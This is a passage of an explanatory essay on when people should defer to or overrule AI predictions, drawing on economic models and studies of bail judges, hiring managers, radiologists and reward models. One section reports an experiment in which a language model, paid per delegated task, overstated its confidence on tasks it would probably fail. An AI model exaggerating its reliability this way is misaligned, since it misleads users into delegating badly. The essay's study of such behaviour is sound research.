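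They point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Their model doesn't need it. The condition fails in the table's example, but the machine's share still grows as e rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Monitoring one more kind of case always lets her find more opportunities, a gain of (1 − e)X for some positive X. It also changes what she gains from spotting costs by eY, where Y can be negative because she now judges the other kinds worse. If the sum is negative, Y must be negative, and a higher e makes the sum more negative. So once she has left a kind of case to the machine, better prediction never gives her a reason to take it back.

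The condition does matter if attention also affects her ability to spot opportunities, as it presumably would. If the two abilities are equal and decline together, the condition determines whether the machine's share rises or falls. Suppose S = 8 and monitoring a fourth kind of case lowers both abilities from 0.7 to 0.6. Without forecasts, she gains 0.63 from monitoring three kinds and 0.60 from monitoring four. With perfect forecasts, she gains 1.47 and 1.56, so better prediction leads her to monitor the fourth kind, which she had neglected. With S = 6, better prediction would tend to make her neglect more kinds.

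Greater complexity can also give the machine more kinds of case to decide, though not always more decisions. Agrawal and his co-authors use "complexity" here to mean a shift towards cases with high stakes, whereas in their many-state model it meant having more states. Take the table's example with e = 0.8, where she monitors three of the four kinds, and suppose that the kind with the highest stakes becomes three times as common as each of the others. A missed cost there now does more harm overall, so she drops another kind and monitors only two. Her share of all decisions falls from 75% to 67%. If that kind instead becomes ten times as common, she monitors only that kind, but her share is 77%.

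### People who work less when the AI is good

A good machine can also weaken a person's reasons to work, because someone may not try to find out which option is best if an AI probably will. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, using a version of Aghion and Tirole's model in which an AI investigates in place of the employer. The AI learns the payoffs with probability E, at no further cost, and then chooses or recommends the employer's favourite project. The employee learns them with probability h, which depends on his effort. The employer decides whether the AI or the employee has the right to choose.

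Effort h costs the person g(h). If the AI has the right to decide, his work is useful only when the AI fails, so he works until the marginal cost g′(h) equals (1 − E)b. If he has the right, he can also replace the AI's choice with his own favourite, so he works until g′(h) equals (1 − βE)b. Having the right never makes him work less, and usually makes him work more. Either way, he works less as the AI improves.

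Suppose effort costs h²/2, b is 1 and α is 0.9. Without an AI, he always learns the payoffs, and the employer gets 0.9B. The table gives her payoff with an AI, as a multiple of B.

| E | AI decides | Employee decides, β = 1 | Employee decides, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 |

When E is 0.8 and the AI decides, the employee learns the payoffs only 20% of the time. The AI's successes are worth 0.8B to the employer, and the employee's work adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9B, or 0.036B. The total of 0.836B is less than she would get without the AI. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before she does better with it.

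This result depends on an employee who does very well alone. With these effort costs, and when the AI decides, a better AI can lower the employer's payoff only if the employee would earn her more than half of B without it. If b were 0.5, he would learn the payoffs half the time and earn her 0.45B, and any AI would raise her payoff.

### Checking the comparison

When β is 1, the employee likes the AI's choice as much as his own, and he works equally hard with or without the right to decide. The employer then gains E(1 − E)(1 − α)B by giving the right to the AI, which is 0.016B when α is 0.9 and E is 0.8. Athey and colleagues instead print the derivative of this gain with respect to E, (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B. Their expression is negative when E is above one half, which would imply that the employee should decide once the AI is fairly good. The actual gain is never negative. It is largest when E is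 one half and zero when the AI always fails or always succeeds.

With the same effort costs and b = 1, the employee should have the right only if

α(2 − E − β) > 1 − βE

When α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, this holds for any E below 0.875. An employee who dislikes the AI's choices works hard to be able to replace them, and the employer benefits because the employee's favourite option is nearly as good for the employer as her own favourite.

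Athey and her co-authors conclude that, with quadratic effort costs, the AI should always have the right to decide. But their formula inverts the ratio of the employee's two effort levels, and the table contains a counterexample: when E and β are both 0.5, the employer gets 0.8B if the employee decides and 0.725B if the AI does. With the ratio corrected, the case for letting the employee decide is stronger when his effort responds more to incentives, which fits the rest of their argument.

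### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI, which differ in who makes the decision and whether the employer wants the AI to be as good as possible.

| Type | Who decides | What the employer wants | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The best AI available | The AI almost always succeeds |
| Augmentation | Employee | A better, less biased AI | The AI is weak, interests agree and effort hardly responds to the AI |
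| Unreliable | AI | An AI that fails more often than it has to | The AI is strong, interests diverge and effort responds strongly |
| Antagonistic | Employee | An AI biased towards projects he dislikes | The AI is weak, interests agree and effort responds strongly |

In the example above, the employer's payoff first falls and then rises as E increases from zero, so she wants either the best AI she can get or none. But a less reliable AI can be better for her when the employee cares more about the result. If b is 2, he learns the payoffs for certain as long as the AI succeeds no more than half the time. With the AI deciding, the employer gets 0.95B when E is 0.5, but only 0.872B when E is 0.8. If only the more reliable AI is available, she gains by restricting it.

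Suppose that α is 0.9, b is 0.8, and β and E are both 0.5. With no AI, the employer gets 0.72B. With an unbiased AI and the employee deciding, she gets 0.74B. Now suppose that the AI is antagonistic and, whenever it succeeds, recommends a project worth 0.8B to her and only 0.1b to him. The employee works harder to avoid needing these recommendations, so his chance of learning the payoffs rises from 60% to 76%. The employer then gets 0.78B, even though the recommendations are worth less to her.

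Both designs require the employee to know how the AI behaves, since a secret restriction or bias wouldn't affect his effort. If he can't tell how good the AI is, he may work too little when it is bad. He also has to stay in the job. Athey and colleagues assume he will, but an employee who learns that his employer chose a tool because it would annoy him may well leave.

### Knowing where the AI errs

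In this model, an AI that hasn't found the best project recommends nothing, so nobody mistakes its failures for successes. The AI also pursues the employer's interests, which may be hard to arrange. Generative AI systems often present wrong answers as confidently as right ones, and they can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, asks when someone should rely on such a system.

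He compares it to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks the AI gets right. For any task between two pylons, the AI has to interpolate, and large errors are likely on long spans. If spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can tolerate an average of 6 metres, a test that gave every span equal weight would wrongly pass the bridge.

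Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but she would still cover 80% of the distance on the longer ones. A better AI therefore makes smaller errors on average but can remain just as uneven. To reduce the average error users experience, a developer should put the next pylon in the middle of the longest span, though a test with equal weights would score that no higher than a pylon anywhere else.

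In the full model, the pylons stand at random points. Using the AI for a task is worth 1 minus the expected squared error there, divided by the largest such error at which the AI is still worth using. This tolerance is lower when mistakes are expensive or hard to check. Someone who can't tell where the AI errs has to use it for everything or for nothing, so she uses it only if the average error is below her tolerance. Someone who can tell uses it only for the tasks where it is good enough. Gans's formulas give these values per task:

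| Tolerance divided by average error | Can't tell where the AI errs | Can tell where it errs | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Improving the AI makes this knowledge more valuable until the AI is good enough to use blindly. After that, further improvement makes the knowledge less valuable, because there are fewer tasks to avoid.

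An AI's average success rate, the E of the previous model, is therefore not enough to determine who should decide. An employer who knows only the average has to give the AI a whole class of decisions or none of them. If she knows where it errs, she can keep the decisions it would get wrong and give it the rest. The person in the limited-attention model should likewise consider the chance of a bad forecast, as well as the stakes, when choosing what to monitor.

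People mostly gain this knowledge by using the AI and checking its output. Gans argues that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways. The knowledge can also go out of date. Someone who has learned to avoid an AI for certain tasks may never find out that a later version does them well.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

If nobody knows whether an answer is right, someone can check it, but checking takes effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. Let p_w and p_a be the probabilities that she and the AI succeed, and φ the probability that she catches an error when the AI makes one. Checked delegation then succeeds with probability

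p_a + (1 − p_a)φp_w

The employer wants the worker to succeed more than she does herself, and bears only part of the cost of her effort. In one example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%.

Suppose that avoiding the effort of doing the task by hand is worth 1.2 to her and that she can't spot the AI's errors. Working by hand adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 1.4 to her, so she doesn't use the AI. If the AI's success rate rises to 67%, working by hand adds only 8 points, worth 1.12, so she hands over the task. The success rate then falls from 75% to 67%, and the employer's payoff from 7.14 to 5.42. The better AI leads to worse work, even though the worker knows exactly how good it is and chooses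 what is best for her.

Getting better at checking can also lower the success rate. If the AI still succeeds 65% of the time, the worker prefers delegating and checking to doing the work herself once she can catch about a quarter of its errors. When she switches, the success rate drops from 75% to about 72%, and it returns to 75% only when she catches more than 38% of the errors.

These changes are sudden because each extra task she delegates is worth the same to her, so she delegates all of them or none. Huang and colleagues find that a cost that grows with her reliance on the AI makes the change more gradual but doesn't remove the problem. If the employer can see how much she checks, rewarding her for checking makes checked delegation more common. Paying her more for success has mixed effects, since the same reward suits some workers and not others.

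Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician from a radiology dataset. Working alone, the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions in 45% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 37%. With the AI, the clinician did so in 39% and took about a third less time than when working alone. The model would lead one to expect this pattern, but the difference between 45% and 39% is only two cases. Huang and colleagues don't claim that the example tests the model, and the larger studies of people who overrule algorithms are a better guide to what happens in practice.

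### Asking the AI how sure it is

Checking would take less effort if the AI reported how likely each answer was to be right, because people could then check only the doubtful ones. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens to such reports when the AI earns a fee for every task a user delegates to it.

Suppose that completing a task is worth 10 to the user. She is certain to succeed if she does it herself, but the effort reduces her payoff by 4. Alternatively, she can pay the AI a fee of 1 to attempt it. She should delegate if the AI's chance of success is above 70%, and an honest AI would report high confidence only when it is. But if she believed every report, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, so exaggerating would not harm the AI's reputation. Arghal and his co-authors prove that honest reporting is therefore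 not an equilibrium in their two-period game. How much the AI exaggerates depends on its reputation and how much it values future fees.

They then gave the AI's role to a large language model and told it its true probability of success on each task, so that a false report couldn't come from ignorance. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail.

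Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of success on half of a user's tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. If it reports honestly, she delegates the easy half and gains 1 per task on average. With the reporting rates from the experiment, a confident report means only a 68% chance of success, just below the level at which delegating is worthwhile. If she takes the reports at face value, she delegates 77% of her tasks and ends up 0.14 per task worse off than if she had done them all herself. If she knows about the exaggeration, she stops delegating and avoids this loss, but she also gives up the gain of 1 per task. Over the full range of beliefs in their model, Arghal and colleagues calculate that the exaggeration eliminates 68% of the possible gains from delegation, and that 71% of this loss would remain even if the user fully accounted for the exaggeration.

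In a second experiment, the language model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It answered 73% of them correctly and reported an average confidence of 82% when asked directly. The game's incentives doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. They also made its reports less informative, reducing the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers from 0.285 to 0.139. The experiments gave the model these incentives explicitly, so they don't show that the assistants people normally use exaggerate for the same reason.

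A person who reviews only the cases that an AI marks as doubtful gives it a good deal of real authority, because the AI decides the rest and its reports determine which cases she sees. If she also checked a random sample of its confident answers, she could estimate how often they were wrong without relying on those reports.

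## Do people decide better when they overrule a prediction?

In the models, a person may miss a hidden cost but never imagines one. Real people do imagine them, and such mistakes can do a lot of harm. In the first numerical example of hidden costs, the risky action paid 10 in the good state, the safe action paid 6, and a hidden cost reduced the 10 to 5. With a perfect forecast, the person gains 1 each time she correctly spots a cost and plays safe. If she only imagined the cost, she loses 5.25 on average, since some of the cases she abandons contain a hidden opportunity. Her overrides (decisions that depart from what the forecast recommends) therefore have to be right at least 84% of the time to do any good. Even if she spots every real cost, imagining one in about 5% of the other good-state cases cancels the benefit.

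In the second example, where the safe action had a payoff of 8 and there was a hidden cost of 7, she gains 5 when she is right to override and loses 3.75 when she is wrong. She needs to be right in only 43% of her overrides to break even. The accuracy people need therefore depends on the payoffs, and whether they reach it is an empirical question.

### Payoffs missing from the data

A payoff that cannot be written into a program is usually missing from the data too. The effect of an override is Δm + Δz, where m is the part of the payoff that somebody measured and z is everything else. The override was right if the sum is positive, but a researcher sees only Δm. Suppose a judge frees a man whom an algorithm would have kept in jail, and he misses his court date. She may have misjudged him, or she may have known that he would lose custody of his daughter if he stayed in jail and thought the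 risk worth taking.

Economists call this problem omitted-payoff bias. It can also make overrides look better than they are, for example if a manager who ignores a hiring test finds people who stay longer but do less work. Some omitted payoffs deserve no weight, such as those of a judge who may want to avoid bad headlines or may dislike certain defendants.

One way to reduce the bias is to check other outcomes the decision-maker might care about. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) for American bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether someone awaiting trial goes home or stays in jail. In their simulation, a policy based on machine predictions could either cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

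Either policy improves one outcome without worsening the other, so it is better than the judges' decisions however one weighs crime against liberty. Judges might care especially about violent crime or racial disparities, so Kleinberg and his co-authors considered those too. Every category of crime fell, and the policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Anyone defending the judges' choices would have to name another benefit large enough to make up for the difference.

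This study compares judges' decisions with an algorithm's. It doesn't test what happens when a judge sees a recommendation and rejects it.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test, an online questionnaire, rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they wanted. After testing began, 445 managers made 91,000 hires from about 400,000 applicants.

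The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, although the firms had paid for weeks of training. Among people who had left, those with green scores stayed 12 days longer on average than those with yellow scores, who stayed 18 days longer than those with red ones. Workers also stayed longer if they were hired after their location introduced the test, so the scores contained useful information.

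Hoffman and his co-authors counted an exception whenever a manager passed over an applicant with a better test score to hire someone else. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

The researchers found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour, which these managers might have wanted even if it meant workers left earlier. They could check this for about a quarter of the hires. There were also few other benefits to look for, because each person worked alone on essentially one task.

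The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks as if she had overruled the test. A manager who did overrule it may have faced an unusually weak group of green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues tried several specifications to limit these problems, but nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions. The result is also an average, so some exceptions may well have been good.

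### Judges who overrule a risk score

Courts offer a better comparison, because many assign cases to judges more or less at random. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses records of 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age and previous convictions, and recommends jail for the 16% of defendants with the highest predicted risk of a new arrest. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to jail one.

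Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up in court or committed a crime if released. This makes it hard to tell how the algorithm would have done with defendants it would have released but the judge jailed. Depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about all jailed defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

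Random assignment helps because different judges see similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low risk scores, and 10% of those released misbehave. Another releases 90%, of whom 12% misbehave. Extending the line through these two points suggests that 14% would misbehave if a judge released everyone in this group, as the algorithm would. Angelova and colleagues make many such estimates, then compare each judge with the algorithm, setting its score cut-off to release the same share of defendants as the judge does.

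In one study of judges, overriding the algorithm increased misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

In 1,000 cases, judges jail about 100 people whom the algorithm would release and release about 86 whom it would jail. The total number released barely changes, but misconduct rises by about 20 cases. The overrides would be worthwhile if, on average, each had an unmeasured benefit large enough to offset roughly a ninth of the harm from a missed court date or new arrest. Keeping a parent at home seems worth that much, but more than half of these overrides put someone in jail, and it is harder to think of a benefit of jailing someone that the misconduct figures omit.

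The law in this city is stricter than that calculation because it lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a man for his daughter's sake would exceed her mandate, however good her reason. Angelova and colleagues also get similar results when they count only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they split defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

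Deciding how many people to release requires judgment in the economists' sense because, like the bank's threshold for refusing a payment, it depends on which mistake is worse. Angelova and her co-authors don't test this decision. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, which tests only how well the judge picks the people to release. Most of the judges are worse forecasters than the algorithm, but they could still be right about how much risk is worth taking.

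### What the better judges know

The remaining 10%, which would be about six judges, make better decisions than the algorithm alone. They override it about as often as the others do, for defendants with similar records and risk scores. Their experience and political affiliations are also similar to the others', but they are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to come from how the judges use information that the algorithm ignores. Judges in this city generally decide before the hearing, using a written report on the defendant, so Angelova and colleagues could read most of what the judges knew. A report might include details of the alleged crime, the fact that the defendant was homeless, or a court officer's note about mental illness or a threat to a victim.

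Angelova and her co-authors trained a new algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions from the same facts the original algorithm used. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so the other information they used probably helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their imitations, which means they would have released safer people if they had applied their own usual standards consistently and ignored everything else in the report.

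The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses and too little to the risks that court officers had noted. They were also more easily swayed by dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive.

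People also follow or reject recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds the results consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For instance, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm had recommended it.

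Elections can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the election, and defendants' misconduct barely changed. A judge may therefore override less often because she is worried about her job, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of how much she knows.

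### Radiologists with an AI and a patient's history

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) controlled what 227 professional radiologists knew when assessing chest X-rays. (Nikhil Agarwal is an economist at MIT, not the Ajay Agrawal who writes about prediction and judgment.) The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan.

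Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and his co-authors measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. They also asked the radiologists for probabilities, which researchers can compare for accuracy even if the doctors disagree about when to treat.

The AI dated from 2019, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw these predictions moved their own estimates towards them, but did not become more accurate on average. The shift improved accuracy when the AI's prediction was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. Seeing the patient's history did improve accuracy.

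More information cannot make people's decisions worse on average if they combine it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If they had only given the prediction too little weight, they would still have done better with the AI than without it, because they would have moved in the right direction but not far enough. Treating the prediction as independent can make them do worse with the AI than without it.

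Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the evidence. The X-ray triples the odds of disease and the patient's history divides them by three, so the correct probability is still 50%. An AI that sees only the X-ray reports 75%. If the radiologist, who has seen both, treats this report as new evidence, she triples the odds again and arrives at 75%, because she has counted the X-ray twice. If she gives the report half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, she still arrives at 63%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 60%, either way she treats a patient she would have correctly left untreated without the AI.

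Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, the best system would send most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, depending on what the AI predicts. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI, so training might change the result.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model how this depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Let v(H) be how much the person's information H can improve a decision if she uses it perfectly, and v(A, H) the same for her information and the AI's together. The AI can then add at most

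v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

It makes her decisions worse if she loses more than this by combining the two badly.

When an AI's evidence overlaps little with a doctor's, the AI can be worth more to her than it would be on its own. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and treatment is worthwhile above a 30% probability. If the doctor's observations multiply the odds by ten, the probability rises to only about 9%. Equally strong evidence from the AI alone would have the same effect, but together they raise the probability to about 50%, which is enough to justify treatment. When the overlap is large, the AI adds little and she counts most of the evidence twice, so she does better without the AI until it is good enough to decide alone. At intermediate levels of overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and a stronger one improves them.

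In all these cases, Amin and colleagues find that the AI should eventually decide alone if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. However, they assume that everyone measures loss in the same known way. Even if a hospital's AI can identify a disease perfectly, someone may still need to find out whether the patient wants treatment.

### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "we should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Agrawal and colleagues used his forecast in a 2019 chapter to illustrate the difference between prediction and judgment. They wrote that radiologists had worried about machines since 1960.

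In the chapter, Agrawal and his co-authors counted reading a scan as prediction and working out what a biopsy is worth as judgment. They asked whether a radiologist was the best person to make this judgment, or whether it would pass to someone later in the process or to a new profession combining radiology and pathology. They did not conclude that radiologists' jobs were safe.

The five years in Hinton's prediction ended in 2021. He was partly right about the accuracy of machines, as the chest X-ray comparison shows, though the radiologists still had information from patient histories that the AI lacked. He was wrong to conclude that hospitals would soon have no use for new radiologists. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues still described AI tools approved for clinical decisions in the United States as typically supporting doctors rather than working alone, though they cite a source from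 2020.

The fact that radiologists still have jobs is only weak evidence that their judgment is valuable. Agarwal and his co-authors mention considerable legal and regulatory obstacles to full automation, which would protect those jobs even if radiologists added nothing. In the experiment, the patient's history helped radiologists work out which disease the patient had, which is prediction. The AI didn't have the history because privacy rules and practical difficulties make such records hard to collect for training. A hospital that overcame those difficulties could remove much of the radiologists' advantage without teaching the AI what patients value.

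### When an override is likely to help

People seem most likely to improve on a forecast when they have relevant information that it leaves out, such as a patient's history or a note about a defendant's mental health. Extra information isn't enough, since the weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones. Medical training isn't enough either. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and others (2021), who find that most departures from guidelines on treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, have no measurable justification. But they also cite Finkelstein and others (2022), who find that doctors and their close relatives are less likely to follow guidelines about their own medication, perhaps because they know more.

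An organisation might want to let only its best people override predictions, but it may struggle to identify them. Estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show reliably who overrides well, even with hundreds of cases per judge on average. It may be easier to regulate the reasons for overrides. A court could require judges to name the information behind each override, then check, for example, whether those based on a note about mental illness turn out better than those based on an address. Angelova and her co-authors suggest teaching judges which factors to consider, such as what a defendant can afford to pay.

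The right number of overrides also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose someone catches half of an AI's mistakes but also overturns 10% of its correct decisions. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she corrects 10 decisions in every 100 and spoils 8, so accuracy rises to 82%. If the AI improves to 90% and her rates stay the same, she corrects 5 and spoils 9, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. She should now override fewer decisions, even though she is no worse at her job.

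The bail, hiring and radiology studies all tested older systems: a points score, a questionnaire and an image classifier from 2019. Where current models make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, people who override them as often as the judges in the bail study did would probably do more harm. People may still have information that a newer model lacks, and they may still double-count evidence that the model has already used.

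A person can also override a recommendation because of payoffs, without doubting the prediction behind it. If a patient has told her doctor that she would refuse surgery whatever the scan showed, the doctor has a good reason to reject a recommendation to operate, even from an AI that is never wrong about tumours. The studies of judges, managers and radiologists don't measure how often people are right about payoffs like hers, because the researchers chose decisions whose results they could score.

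## Can a learned system acquire judgment from human choices?

A machine trained on a loan officer's refusals may take over a judgment that she never described. In a July 2017 draft, Agrawal and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that working out payoffs takes human understanding of the situation and "is not a prediction problem." By May 2018, they called judgment uniquely human only "at the moment."

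### Which judgments leave a record

A machine can learn a judgment from someone's choices only if the judgment changes those choices. In the first numerical example of hidden opportunities and hidden costs, each was present in a fifth of cases. Someone who spots all of them and has a perfect forecast will go against the forecast in 100 of every 1,000 decisions, always because of a hidden cost. She also notices the opportunities, but they only give her another reason to take a risk she was already going to take, so her recorded choices would be the same if she had missed them.

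For this reason, Agrawal and colleagues suggest sometimes withholding the forecast, so that the machine can also observe judgment about good news. In the example, this lowers the value of a decision from 8.10 to 6.30, a loss of 1.80. An opportunity turns up in one case in five, so the average loss per recorded example is 9. The examples may not be worth that loss. Knowing about opportunities is useless when the forecast is perfect, and a machine that often has no forecast to give will collect such examples anyway.

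They also name limits on how much judgment a machine could absorb. One is that some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to learn from. Suppose a hidden cost affects one loan application in 2,000 and a machine needs 50 refusals to learn to recognise it. It would need data from 100,000 applications, which a national bank might have but a single branch never will. Whether an event is too rare therefore depends partly on how many people's decisions a system can pool.

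Privacy limits what can be pooled. If people refuse to give a machine certain information, a person who has it can still use it, as the radiologists did with patient histories that the AI lacked.

The last limit is that a system can learn judgment from people's choices only if they cooperate. A loan officer who expects the system to replace her could refuse some applications at random. If she adds 100 random refusals to 100 genuine ones, half the refusals in the training data are misleading. Her employer may notice the lost business, so she would be safer doing the job well and saying nothing useful about her reasons. The bank could pay outsiders to provide examples instead, but they may not have the judgment it wants to copy.

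A system that learns from people's choices will also copy any bias they apply consistently, but it can leave out their erratic mistakes, as the algorithms that imitated the weaker bail judges did.

### Judgment from experience

Sometimes people can't work out a payoff by thinking and have to try the action to learn it, as Agrawal and his co-authors assume in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018).

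Suppose a safe action pays 6, and a risky one is equally likely to pay 10 or 0 in each of two equally likely states. The risky payoff in each state is fixed, but a person learns it only by trying the action there. She tries it in the first state and gets nothing. Without a forecast of the state, she has no reason to try again, because even if the risky action paid 10 in the second state, it would average only 5. With a forecast, she can try it in the second state alone. She gives up 1 on average by trying it, but half the time she learns that it pays 4 more than the safe action whenever that state recurs. Prediction can therefore make experience worth acquiring, and it also leads to choices that a machine could learn from.

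Experience also changes what people will pay for forecasts. Suppose someone has learned that the risky action yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second. A forecast is worth 2 to her for her next decision. It is worth 0.5 to someone who knows only the yield in the first state, and nothing to someone who has learned that the same action is best in both states. A seller who charges everyone 2 loses the customer who values the forecast at 0.5, while a seller who charges 0.5 leaves the customer who values it at 2 with a gain of 1.5.

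The July 2017 draft already reports the general result that a seller cannot capture the full value of its predictions. If buyers had to commit before gaining any experience, they would all be alike, and the seller could charge each the average value.

A company that sells forecasts and sees what customers do after each one may learn their payoffs as well as the customers do. New customers might then not need to learn their own payoffs through experience, as long as those payoffs are similar to earlier customers'. Payoffs are more likely to be similar among banks than among patients.

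### From comparisons to a reward

Developers of language models pay people to make choices rather than waiting for such records to accumulate. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then use many of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a single score instead of text.

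The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score r and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If people prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, so A should score higher than B by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If they also prefer B to C 75% of the time, A should score 2.20 more than C. The model then predicts that people will choose A over C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

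That prediction can be wrong. Suppose people choose A over C only 60% of the time, perhaps because they look for different things when they compare different pairs. No set of scores fits all three figures. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 62%, 62% and 73%. If equal majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all three answers get the same score. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a single score can represent only preferences without such cycles.

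The last step is to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the version that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, developers maximise the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If τ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/τ)

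Suppose the original model gives answer A to 20% of requests and answer B to the rest, and the reward model scores A 1.10 higher than B. With the penalty weight τ at 1, A's share rises to 43%. With τ at 0.25, it rises to 95%. A weaker penalty therefore gives more influence to whatever the reward model has learned, including its mistakes.

As with recognising faces, nobody in this process has to say what makes an answer good.

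### What a choice reveals about a payoff

The gap between two of a reward model's scores measures how predictably people choose, rather than how much they gain. Almost everyone would take $10 over $9, so the model would score them far apart. If people split evenly over a risky operation, the model would score having it and refusing it about the same, although the choice matters far more to each of them. The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score would change none of the predictions, so comparisons alone cannot show whether the better of two answers is any good.

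The bank with the fraud model needs to know how bad each mistake is, and the choices people make under uncertainty can reveal that. Suppose an employee approves payments with a fraud probability below 5% and refuses the rest. If an approved fraud costs $200, she is acting as if refusing an honest customer costs about $10.50. A machine could infer this figure from her choices without anyone stating it.

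But the inference requires knowing what she believes. If she thinks the fraud model doubles the true risk, she is refusing payments when she believes the probability of fraud is above 2.5%, and the cost of refusing an honest customer is about $5. A machine that used the model's forecast in place of her belief would infer twice that amount. A list of approvals and refusals isn't enough to separate her beliefs from her values. The machine would also have to ask her how likely she thinks fraud is, or vary the cases enough to tell the two apart.

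### Models as judges

Developers can have a language model evaluate answers instead of training a reward model. They give it a rubric and an answer and ask whether the answer meets the rubric, or give it two answers and ask which is better. This works where people can describe at least roughly what they want.

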